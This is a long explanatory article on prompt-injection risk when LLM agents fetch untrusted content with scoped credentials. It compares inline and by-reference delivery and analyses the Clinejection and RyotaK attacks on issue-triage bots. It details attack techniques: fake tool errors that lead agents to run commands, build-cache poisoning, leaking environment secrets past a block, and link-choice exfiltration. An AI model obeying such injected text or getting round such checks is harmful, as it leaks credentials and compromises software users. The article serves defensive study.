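# Giving LLM agents scoped credentials to fetch untrusted content by reference

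## Agents, prompt injection and access tokens

An LLM agent is a large language model that calls tools and reads what they return in a loop until a task is done. Many useful agents work on text from strangers. A support agent reads customers' emails, and a coding agent reads bug reports from anyone with an account. Some strangers put instructions for the agent into that text.

The operator of such an agent can hand over the text in two ways. With inline delivery, software copies it into the agent's prompt before the agent starts. With delivery by reference, the prompt contains only an identifier, such as an issue number or a message ID, and the agent later fetches the content with a scoped credential. A scoped credential is a token or key that permits only stated operations on stated resources, often for a limited time. Delivery by reference keeps a stranger's words out of the initial prompt,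 which makes it look safer, but the agent usually still has to read those words and can now also use a credential that it would not need with inline delivery.

### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, meaning the software around the model, builds a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model writes a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

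All the text that the model reads at a given step is its context. In Codex this starts with a system message, the tool definitions and the operator's instructions, followed by a description of the working environment and the user's request. After that comes a growing list of tool calls and their results. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. A stranger's text that enters at step 3 is therefore normally still there at step 30, when the model may be using quite different tools. (Codex does replace the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length.)

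Each message in a model's context has a role label, which is supposed to determine whose instructions the model follows. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. Tool results have no authority, and neither does quoted or untrusted text inside another message. But unquoted text in a user message counts as the user's instruction, so an operator who pastes a stranger's text there without marking it gives the stranger the user's authority under these rules. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match the document.

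### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A model learns the ranking of roles in training, and nothing in its architecture enforces it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how sources with different levels of trust end up in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which the same layers of the network process.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries solve that problem by making the database treat the input as data, whatever it contains. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models may never have an equivalent solution, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Operators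 can reduce the risk by putting markers around untrusted text or adding a warning, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts these measures as good engineering practice, not as a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives direct evidence that wording can outweigh role tags. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text inside different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate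 rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Models confuse pasted text with the user's own words even when nobody is attacking. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which the user pastes a text and then types a stray remark on the next line. The models incorporated the remark into the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases, depending on the model. A blank line before the remark did not help. Markers around the pasted text reduced the error rate in 19 of the 20 models (for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 32.0% to 11.7%), and adding an instruction to leave out everything outside the markers reduced it to zero in the three frontier models. The study did not test prompt injection, in which a model makes the opposite mistake and treats data as the user's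 instructions. But a prompt that contains untrusted content inline relies on the model to make the same distinction.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, or more strictly indirect prompt injection, is text in the data an agent reads that gets the agent to follow the text's author instead of its operator or user. Many writers also include direct injection, where the attacker is the person typing to the model. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore them. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", reserves it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and calls a user's attempts to trick a model jailbreaking.

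David C gives an example of indirect prompt injection in which a recruiter has a model score CVs against a list of requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has changed the outcome without having access to the recruiter's system. The model may also ignore the line. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as separate events, a distinction that is useful when reading test results.

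Those results have improved a great deal. In August 2026, Willison reported on a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Software around the model is partly responsible. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, auto mode scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Across 129 browser scenarios, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 3.7% to 0%.

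Willison wanted more independent confirmation. His concern is that a project's documentation might tell the agent to run a harmless-looking setup package that is malicious, and it is hard to see what a scanner would flag. A fixed set of scenarios is also easier to defend against than an attacker who keeps adapting. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers got through almost every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores, though those models were older. Attempts are also becoming more common. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious injections on public web pages in February 2026 than in the previous November. An operator can reasonably expect a hijack to be rare with the newest models and still plan for one.

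### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Planning for a hijack means working out the blast radius, which is everything a hijacked agent could read, change or send with its access. David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and has some way to send data out. Willison calls these three conditions the lethal trifecta. The attacker's text in the untrusted content steers the agent into collecting the private data and sending it out. A link or an image address can be enough, since loading either one makes a request to a server.

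Operators often create all three conditions by accident. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, so that one connector (an "MCP server") works with any agent that supports it. Willison objects that MCP encourages people to mix tools without considering what those tools can do together. Sometimes a single connector meets all three conditions. GitHub's own MCP server could read both private repositories and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could open pull requests (proposed code changes) that leaked the private data. Willison advises removing one of the three conditions, and the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict.

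Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should run only with a human's approval or another reliable check. C is wider than Willison's third condition, because an agent that deletes files does damage even if it sends no data out. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the operator can limit it to mail from trusted senders (no A), keep it away from real inboxes (no B), or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (a restricted C).

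Neither rule is a guarantee. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, calls them helpful heuristics in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, and points to attacks that worked with only two of the three properties present. Human approval is also a weak defence for an agent with all three properties if people approve most dangerous commands, as they did in a study that Anthropic published and Willison relayed. In that study, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and were each asked once to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

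### Tokens, scopes and environment variables

An access token is a string that a program sends with its requests to an online service. The service looks it up to find whose account it stands for and what it allows. Most tokens work for anyone who has them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or the owner cancels it.

A permission scope defines what a token allows and on which resources. It might only allow reading issues in one repository, or it might allow changing code in every repository the token's owner has. Scope mattered in a case Willison discussed in 2025, in which researchers showed that a coding agent connected to Supabase, a database service, could leak private records after reading a malicious support ticket. The agent had a role that bypassed the database's access rules, and it could write what it found into the ticket, where the attacker would see it. Supabase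 recommends a read-only connection limited to one project, which prevents the agent from writing to the ticket. The agent can still read everything in the project, and Willison considered even that an enormous risk.

Operators often keep tokens in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This keeps the token out of the code and the prompt, but not necessarily out of the agent's reach. Programs normally pass their environment variables to any program they launch, so an agent that can run shell commands can often print them.

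### A bot that labels issues

A small example, a bot that labels new GitHub issues, is enough to compare the two ways of delivering text, and attackers have targeted real bots of this kind. An issue is a bug report, question or request posted to a code repository, and nearly anyone with a GitHub account can post one in a public repository. A GitHub Actions workflow is a file in the repository that lists steps for GitHub to run automatically when an event occurs, such as someone posting an issue. In this example, the workflow starts an agent, which answers with one of three labels. A final step in ordinary code checks that the answer is one of the three and applies it.

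With inline delivery, the workflow fills in the title and body before the model runs:

```
Choose a label for this issue: bug, feature or question.
Answer with the label only.

Title: {issue_title}
Body: {issue_body}
```

With delivery by reference, the prompt has only a number:

```
Choose a label for issue 4127: bug, feature or question.
Answer with the label only.

To read the issue, call get_issue. The tool has a token
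that can read issues in this repository and do nothing else.
```

The new design has three parts: an identifier (4127), a credential (the read-only token) and a fetch (the call to `get_issue`). Dereferencing means fetching the content that a reference points to. In this version, the agent itself dereferences the identifier and reads the result, but some designs use two models so that the model that chooses the actions never sees the text.

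The inline bot needs no access to GitHub, because the workflow has already read the issue. The second bot can read issues itself. In a public repository, anyone can already read them, but in a private one this access may extend to every other issue, including those describing unfixed security problems. Under the Rule of Two, the agent already had A and may now have B as well.

People usually want this design because it may reduce the risk of prompt injection. The body of issue 4127 enters the model's context either way, but fetching it by reference puts it in a tool result instead of the user's message. The benefit depends on how differently models treat text labelled as a tool result.

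The bot is harder to audit with the second prompt than with the inline one. A saved copy of the inline prompt contains exactly the words the model read, but the second prompt has only the issue's number in their place, and the author of issue 4127 can edit the issue after the bot has read it.

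## Kinds of reference, and who opens them

People use "delivery by reference" for several designs, including some that give the model the same prompt as inline delivery would. In the strict sense, the term means that the model choosing the agent's actions starts with an identifier but none of the content, and that something uses a credential to fetch the content after the run has started.

### Five arrangements

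Operators have five main ways of getting a stranger's text to a model.

| Arrangement | When the text enters a context | Which model reads it | Who needs a credential for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pasted into the prompt | Before the first step | The agent | Nobody during the run |
| Text in an environment variable or file | When the agent reads the variable or file | The agent | Nobody during the run |
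| Identifier that the harness resolves | Before the first step | The agent | The harness |
| Identifier that the agent resolves with a tool | When the tool returns its result | The agent | The agent or its tool |
| Handle that the planning model never opens | When software passes the content on | A quarantined model, which cannot act | The software that opens the handle |

Environment variables are a common fix for GitHub workflows that paste outside text into an agent's prompt. sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule* describes an automatic check that warns when a workflow does this with an issue title, a comment or similar text. It recommends putting the text in a variable and telling the agent to read that. The agent then needs no access to GitHub, because the workflow has already copied the text onto the machine, but it does need a way to read its environment. This is usually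 a shell, which also exposes any keys kept there. Access to a file is easier to restrict, since the operator can supply a tool that opens only that file. In both cases the text enters the context once the agent reads it. sisaku-security expects the model to then treat the text as data, but whether it does depends on its training.

The design most easily mistaken for delivery by reference is one in which the harness resolves the identifier. A queue sends "issue 4127" to the harness, which fetches the issue, fills in the prompt template and starts the model. Someone reviewing the queue or the configuration sees only a number, but the model gets the same prompt as with pasted text, so injected instructions are just as likely to work. The design still has an advantage because ordinary code holds the credential and fetches one issue, and nothing written in the issue can make that code fetch another.

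When the agent resolves the identifier itself, text in the issue can lead it to fetch other issues, unless the credential works only for issue 4127. sisaku-security also suggests letting the agent resolve the identifier, with a prompt that contains the repository name, the issue number and an instruction to fetch the rest.

With a handle, the planning model might have only the label `doc_1`. When it requests the document's category, software passes the document to a quarantined model, which returns one of three permitted answers. The planning model has chosen what to do without reading any of the document. Only this arrangement and the identifier that the agent resolves meet both conditions of the strict definition.

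Claude Code's tool for reading web pages falls between those two. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (Shilkov, 2025) describes how the tool returns a short written answer about the page, under rules that limit quotation and require paraphrase for everything else. Shilkov thinks this filters out injection attempts. It probably removes many, but the page's author influences the answer, and an instruction could survive paraphrase in free text, though not in a choice among three fixed labels.

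Engineers used references in this way long before agents. In Microsoft's *Claim-Check pattern*, a sender puts a large payload in a data store and sends only a token through the messaging system. The receiver uses the token to collect the payload from the store. The main purpose is to keep large messages from overloading the messaging system, though Microsoft also recommends the pattern for sensitive data that should be kept out of that system. The pattern protects the messaging system, but the receiver still opens the payload and has to handle whatever is in it. A planning model that passes on an unopened handle is like the messaging system, while an agent that calls `get_issue` is like the receiver.

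### Which identifiers are safe to put in a prompt

An identifier that a stranger can write is itself untrusted text. It matters who chooses its value and which characters the value can contain.

GitHub assigns issue numbers, which contain only digits. An attacker can post issues until one gets a particular number, but cannot put an instruction in that number. Contributors can also influence a commit hash, the fingerprint that identifies one version of the code, by changing what they submit, but they cannot write an instruction in hexadecimal digits. sisaku-security's check allows both, along with the name of the repository in which the workflow runs. Lobacevski (2021), in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, had already made almost the same distinction to protect workflows from injected shell commands, and counted pull request numbers among the values that an attacker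 is unlikely to control.

Branch names fail on both counts. Whoever opens a pull request chooses the name of its source branch, and GitHub's *Script injections* gives an example of a valid branch name that runs a command if a workflow copies it into a shell script. Git does not allow spaces or colons in branch names, so an attacker must work around this to run a command, but hardly needs to when addressing a model, since models easily read words joined by hyphens. GitHub also warns about email addresses, labels and any event field whose name ends in `name`, `ref` or `title`.

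File names are even more permissive. Most systems let them contain spaces and run to a couple of hundred characters, and contributors name the files they add. A code review bot whose prompt lists the changed files therefore receives a stranger's text inline, even if it fetches the files' contents later through a tool. The operator can avoid this by passing only the pull request's number and letting the tool look up the file names, which then at least arrive as a tool result. Ordinary code can enforce the rule for numbers by accepting only digits.

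### URLs can carry text in and data out

A URL is the least safe of the common identifiers, even when it points to an honest site. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks, showed that an attacker can add instructions after the # sign in a legitimate URL without changing the page. Browsers use that part of the URL to find a place on the page and do not send it to the website, so the site's owner would find nothing unusual in the server logs. Some AI browsers, however, gave the full URL to their assistants, which followed the instructions. *HashJack demo hides malicious instructions in URL* (Hurley, 2025) reports that Microsoft and Perplexity fixed their products after the demonstration. A harness can prevent this particular trick by deleting the # and everything after it before the model reads the URL.

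The outbound risk is harder to remove. When an agent fetches an issue by number, the request goes to GitHub, which the operator chose, but a URL can send the request to any server, which also receives the full address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. Injected text causes the model to request an address on the attacker's site with private data written into it, and the attacker reads the data in the site's logs. A tool that can fetch any URL therefore supplies two of the three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta: untrusted content and a way to send data out.

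Anthropic's web fetch tool, which developers can enable when they use Claude through its API, fetches only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, these URLs can come from the user's messages, the results of the developer's own tools, or the results of earlier web searches and fetches, and Claude may not construct a URL itself. Software enforces this restriction, so a hijacked model cannot ignore it. Anthropic still warns of a remaining risk and advises against using the tool where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data.

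When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison objected in *Claude API* that the first two places are often full of untrusted text. Many applications paste text from strangers into the user message, and a developer's own tools may return such text too, so an attacker's URL can pass the check. He thought the most valuable part was the ban on URLs that Claude constructs itself, because the usual attack needs the model to write stolen data into a URL. He preferred a stronger setting, a list of permitted domains, but noted that it is tricky to be sure a domain offers no way to get data out.

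The third place was also exploitable. In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's chat app. Paul built a site whose pages linked to further pages, one for each letter of the alphabet, and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's details by following the links. Claude only chose among URLs it had been shown, but the order of its choices gave Paul the user's name, home city and employer. Each choice among the 26 links revealed one letter, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetched.

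On the API, those links still work by default. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a newer Chinese edition of the documentation, lists them among the permitted sources, but a setting called `url_sources` now lets developers switch off any of the three. Developers can also use it to exclude a specific tool by name. This helps when a tool runs code that Claude writes, because Claude can have the code print a URL, which comes back as a tool result and becomes fetchable. Anthropic also blocks URLs that seem to contain a password or key, unless the secret appears in the system prompt or the text of a user message. Developers can cap the number of fetches in a turn, which limits how many letters an attack like Paul's can extract, but there is no cap by default.

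OpenAI's agents instead load a URL automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address in public. An address containing a user's data will almost never pass this test. For other URLs, the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites insufficient because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

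This too leaves a small channel. An attacker can publish a fixed page for each letter, wait for the crawler to find them all, and have the agent visit them in the order that spells out the data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* proposes blocking repeat visits to the same URL within a session, or answering them from a stored copy, so the attacker cannot use the same letter twice. This narrows the channel but does not close it, because any agent that can choose among several addresses on an attacker's site can send information through its choice.

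### Names and capabilities

Issue number 4127 is a name. It identifies the issue, and the token separately grants permission to read it. A capability is a reference that includes the permission, so anyone who has the reference can use it.

The distinction is older than the web. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let it overwrite the billing data.

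Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for which file. He considered the obvious repairs, but rejecting every file in another directory would have blocked legitimate output, and checking for the billing file's name would have missed other sensitive files. Tymshare added a way for programs to select one of two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was to replace names with capabilities. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would have another for its statistics. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

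Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies the story to AI agents and recommends the same remedy. Agents are arguably worse deputies than the compiler, because they can pick up a name from any sentence they read, while the compiler took file names only from the field meant for them. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves formally that name-based and capability-based systems differ fundamentally, not just in notation.

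Consider a support agent that summarises log files that customers upload. The company stores them in S3, Amazon's file storage service. With a name, the prompt is:

```
Summarise the log file ticket-881/log.txt.
Use read_file to open it.
```

The `read_file` tool has a credential for the whole upload folder. Suppose the log contains an instruction to open ticket 882's file as well and include it in the reply. If the agent complies, the tool requests that file with the same credential. S3 checks only whether the credential covers the file, which it does, so the customer who filed ticket 881 receives another customer's data.

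With a capability, the harness first creates a presigned URL, which is a download address with an expiry time and a cryptographic signature:

```
Summarise the log file at this address:
{presigned_url}
```

The agent's download tool has no credential of its own. The signature covers the rest of the request, including the file's path, so changing 881 to 882 makes the address invalid. The line in the log can still distort the summary, but it cannot get the agent to open another customer's upload.

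A leaked reference has different consequences in the two designs. Someone who finds the name `ticket-881/log.txt` learns that the ticket has a log file but cannot open it. A leak of the tool's credential would be far worse, since it opens every upload. Someone who finds the presigned URL can download the file. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes these URLs as bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use repeatedly until they expire. The maximum lifetime is seven days, but a harness can choose a much shorter one. AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* describes 60 seconds as practical under the right conditions.

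To cancel a leaked URL early, the company has to withdraw the permissions or credentials behind the signature, which can also disable other URLs that depend on them. Many programs log the addresses they request, so AWS recommends deleting the signature from those logs. Saved transcripts of an agent's run are another place to check, because the prompt contains the URL, which is a working credential until it expires.

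How much a leak matters also depends on who gets the URL. If the customer planted the malicious line and gets the agent to send them the URL, they can download their own log, which they already had. But a log file often records text from third parties, such as requests from visitors to the customer's website. If one of those visitors wrote the line, the URL gives them a file they had never seen.

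Capabilities protect an agent only if it has no other, broader access. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to their old permission rules sometimes got the disadvantages of both. A support agent that works from presigned URLs but keeps its old `read_file` tool is as easy to confuse as before. An agent that holds capabilities for two customers' files in one run can copy from one customer's files into its answer about the other, so each run should have only one customer's files.

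Presigned URLs are also too long for Anthropic's web fetch tool, which limits URLs to 250 characters. In the standard format, the part that holds the signature and expiry time is longer than that by itself. An operator needs a separate download tool anyway, and that tool can keep the URL in the harness and give the model a short label such as `file_1`. The label means nothing outside the run, so a leaked transcript no longer gives anyone access to the file.

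## Two issue-triage bots that were attacked

In January 2026, two security researchers separately reported that a stranger could hijack a real issue-triage bot by opening a GitHub issue. One bot belonged to Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, and the other to Anthropic. Cline pasted the issue's title into its bot's prompt. Anthropic put only the repository's name and the issue number in the prompt, and its bot fetched the issue's text. Both bots ran on Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which lets a GitHub workflow start Claude Code, so their settings are easy to compare. Fetching the text did not protect Anthropic's bot, and one variant of the attack depended on the fetch.

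### Cline's bot

Cline added its bot on 21 December 2025 to give new issues a first response. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, reproduces the configuration. For each run, the workflow filled in three details of the issue:

```
Issue: #{issue_number}
Title: {issue_title}
Author: @{username}
```

The agent could have used the number to look up the title. Of the three values, only the title can hold a full sentence written by a stranger. Aikido Security had warned about this pattern in its PromptPwnd report the same month.

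By default, the action runs only for people who can change the repository's code. Cline set `allowed_non_write_users` to `"*"`, which let anyone with a GitHub account start the bot by opening an issue. A bot that answers the public needs something like this, but Cline also gave the agent eight tools, which let it read, write, edit and search files, search the web, fetch web pages, and run any shell command.

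In the test title, Khan falsely claimed that a tool had failed and that the agent had to install a helper package before continuing. Package managers can run a script from a package while installing it, so the attacker's code runs before the model can inspect it. Khan tested this in a copy of Cline's repository with Khan's own API key. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, installed the package in every attempt.

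### How a restricted token led to publishing credentials

According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, Cline had restricted the bot's GitHub token to reading the repository and writing to issues, so it could not change code. The only other secret in the job was the API key for Claude. Someone who looked only at these two credentials would have expected an attack to result in some vandalised issues and a stolen API key.

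The shell gave the attacker a third resource, the build cache, where GitHub keeps files such as downloaded packages so that later runs can reuse them. Workflows that run on a repository's default branch (normally the main version of the code) share one cache, and any of them can write to it. Cline's nightly release workflow loaded packages from this cache and had access to the credentials for publishing new versions. The attacker could therefore steal those credentials by altering a cached package, even though the triage bot never had access to them.

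A workflow cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. Code in the triage job could therefore fill the cache to force out the genuine files, then save altered ones in their place. Until November 2025, GitHub deleted excess entries once a day. It then began deleting them immediately, which made the attack practical within a single run.

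Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Clinejection*, attributes the problem to the two workflows sharing a cache key, the label a workflow uses to store and find an entry. Khan and Rizwan describe a wider weakness. The triage job could write entries under any key, even if its own steps never used the cache, so giving it a different key would not have helped.

The credentials Cline used to publish nightly test releases could also publish ordinary releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, the two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension, tie a token to the publisher, and Cline published both versions under one identity. npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, can limit a token to one package, but Cline published both versions as the same package. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs, and many editors update their extensions automatically.

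### The unrevoked token

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without getting a substantive answer, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing token.

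Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Rizwan explains that staff checked npm's management page for the organisation and saw no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change apart from the version number was a script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent. Within about eight hours, Cline had published a clean version and revoked the right token.

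Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, counted about 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised version. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the impact as low because OpenClaw, which the attacker chose to install, is not malicious and the script did not start OpenClaw's background service (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacker could have used the same token to publish a version that stole developers' passwords. Cline found no unauthorised releases of its editor extensions.

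### What is known about the attacker

Khan demonstrated that an issue title could get the agent to run a stranger's code. Khan inferred the rest of the route, from the cache to the publishing tokens, using Cline's configuration and earlier work on the same technique. Khan did not test on Cline's own repository, and said so again in an update that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces. Khan writes only that whoever published version 2.3.0 had "presumably" exploited the same flaw.

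The best evidence about that person comes from Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Bargury found a deleted issue in a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened it in Cline's repository on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published anything. The issue's title contained an injection that closely followed one in Khan's test repository, which had been public. Within about five minutes, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". Khan had separately noticed unusual failures in Cline's nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February that looked like traces of a cache-poisoning tool Khan had written.

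Bargury is highly confident that this account stole the token and published the release. The dates are consistent with this, but neither the issue nor the failed builds show who took the token or who used it three weeks later. Bargury also thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, partly because it had attacked an automation test repository at the software company New Relic a day earlier. In that attempt, the account put a command in a branch name, one of the identifiers that strangers can write.

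Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after Khan's disclosure. The release appeared that day, but Cline had removed the bot on the day of the disclosure. If the attacker got the token through the bot, they must have hijacked it before Cline removed it, while Khan's private report was still unanswered.

### Anthropic's triage workflow

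RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, studied the workflow that triaged issues in Anthropic's Claude Code repository. The part of the prompt that identified the issue, slightly shortened, was:

```
REPO: {repository}
ISSUE_NUMBER: {issue_number}
Start by using get_issue to get the issue details.
```

Neither value can contain a stranger's instructions. The agent also had far fewer tools than Cline's. It could list the available labels, read an issue and its comments, search and list issues, and update an issue. It had no general permission to run shell commands.

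An attacker could still hijack the agent. RyotaK (2026) explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the malicious issue's description looked like an error message. According to this fake error, the tool had failed to read the description, and the agent should try again using commands the attacker supplied. The tool had worked correctly, and the fake error was the description itself. Claude mistook it for a real error and tried to recover by running the commands.

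Fetching may even have made the fake error more convincing. When a tool fails, the harness normally returns the error message where the result would have been, and a useful agent tries something else. A fake error in a fetched issue appears in the same place. Khan's issue title also claimed that a tool had failed, but it was in the prompt, before any tool had run. A harness can correctly label each result as a success or a failure, but this only helps if the model gives the label more weight than the result's text.

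RyotaK notes that the short fake error did not work reliably by itself, and consistent success took more careful wording. Khan reports no such difficulty with Cline's bot. The two researchers used different wording against agents with different tools and tasks, so this difference does not show that fetched text is safer.

### From reading an issue to controlling a repository

RyotaK found that Anthropic's agent could reach valuable secrets and had several ways to publish them. Hijacking it was therefore more serious than hijacking an agent that could only choose labels, which would have been a nuisance.

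The secrets were in the environment variables. Claude Code runs some shell commands without asking for approval, including ones that display a file. Linux exposes a process's environment variables as a file, so these commands can print them. Claude Code blocked the simplest attempts, but RyotaK found ways around the block.

Two of these variables let a workflow request a signed statement of its identity from GitHub. The action sends this statement to Anthropic's server and receives a token for the Claude GitHub app, which can change a repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. An attacker with the two variables can make the same exchange from another machine and get a token that can change the code, even if the workflow's own token can only edit issues.

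The attacker could get the secrets out through the tool for updating issues. A triage bot needs to set labels, but this tool could also rewrite an issue's description, which anyone can read in a public repository. The agent therefore met all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta. This is easy to miss in a public repository, where the only private data are the credentials on the machine.

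Removing the update tool would not have been enough. By default, the action posted a summary of the agent's work on the run's page, which was also public. A hijacked agent could include a secret in that summary without calling any tool.

The command for fetching issues was another way to send data out. Some workflows fetch an issue with GitHub's command-line program instead of a dedicated tool. GitHub's manual page for the command, *gh-issue-view*, shows that it accepts either an issue number or a URL. An option also lets the caller select another repository, even on another host. An operator might allow the command as a read-only operation, expecting the agent to supply a number, but a hijacked agent can supply a URL that carries a secret to the attacker's server.

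Strangers could start Anthropic's triage workflow because it had the same `"*"` setting as Cline's. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky but suggested that labelling issues was an acceptable use. Anthropic's published example for issue triage included the setting, and many projects copied the example.

RyotaK also found a way to start workflows that did not have this setting. The action trusted every GitHub App, a type of automated account, on the assumption that a repository's administrators had installed it. But anyone can register an app, and an app can open issues in public repositories where it isn't installed. A similar workflow ran in the repository that contains the action's code. An attacker who took over that repository could have changed the action and reached every project that used it.

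RyotaK tested this only in private experiments on their own repositories. The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used the route through Anthropic's repository to attack a live target. Attackers did exploit variants of the misconfiguration elsewhere, and RyotaK lists Cline as a similar case.

### Editing an issue before the agent reads it

The RyotaK attack that reveals the most about delivery by reference combined two workflows. The first was the public triage workflow, whose GitHub token could edit any issue in the repository. The second, which Anthropic's setup creates by default, starts when someone with write access mentions `@claude` in an issue or comment, and it can obtain the powerful app token.

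The attacker first opens an issue that gets the triage agent to reveal its token in the public summary, then waits for a trusted user to mention Claude. The action checks that user's permissions and approves the run. Before the agent fetches the issue, the attacker uses the stolen token to edit it. The agent then reads the attacker's instructions in an issue that a trusted user wrote, and can leak credentials that the attacker can use to take control of the repository.

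The action correctly confirmed that a trusted user had written the issue, but the text had been edited by the time the agent acted on it. GitHub includes the text of a new issue in the event that starts a workflow, so a prompt filled in from that event would have contained the trusted user's original words. Delivering the text inline this way would have kept the edit from reaching the agent, though a stranger's own issue could still have hijacked the agent.

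Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run was triggered. This defense depends on the exact cut-off, and Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a way, found later, to move it.

### The fixes

RyotaK reported the flaw involving GitHub Apps on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within four days. RyotaK reported the other problems on 17 January. These took several rounds of fixes between February and April because RyotaK kept finding ways around them. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total. Version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes.

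Besides ignoring edited issues, Anthropic by default blocked apps from starting workflows and turned off the public summary unless an operator enables it. It also began removing credentials from the environment of programs that Claude Code launches. According to Anthropic's notes for version 1.0.77, this happens automatically in workflows that users without write access can start, and covers Anthropic and cloud-provider credentials. The main Claude Code process keeps these credentials because it needs a key to call the model.

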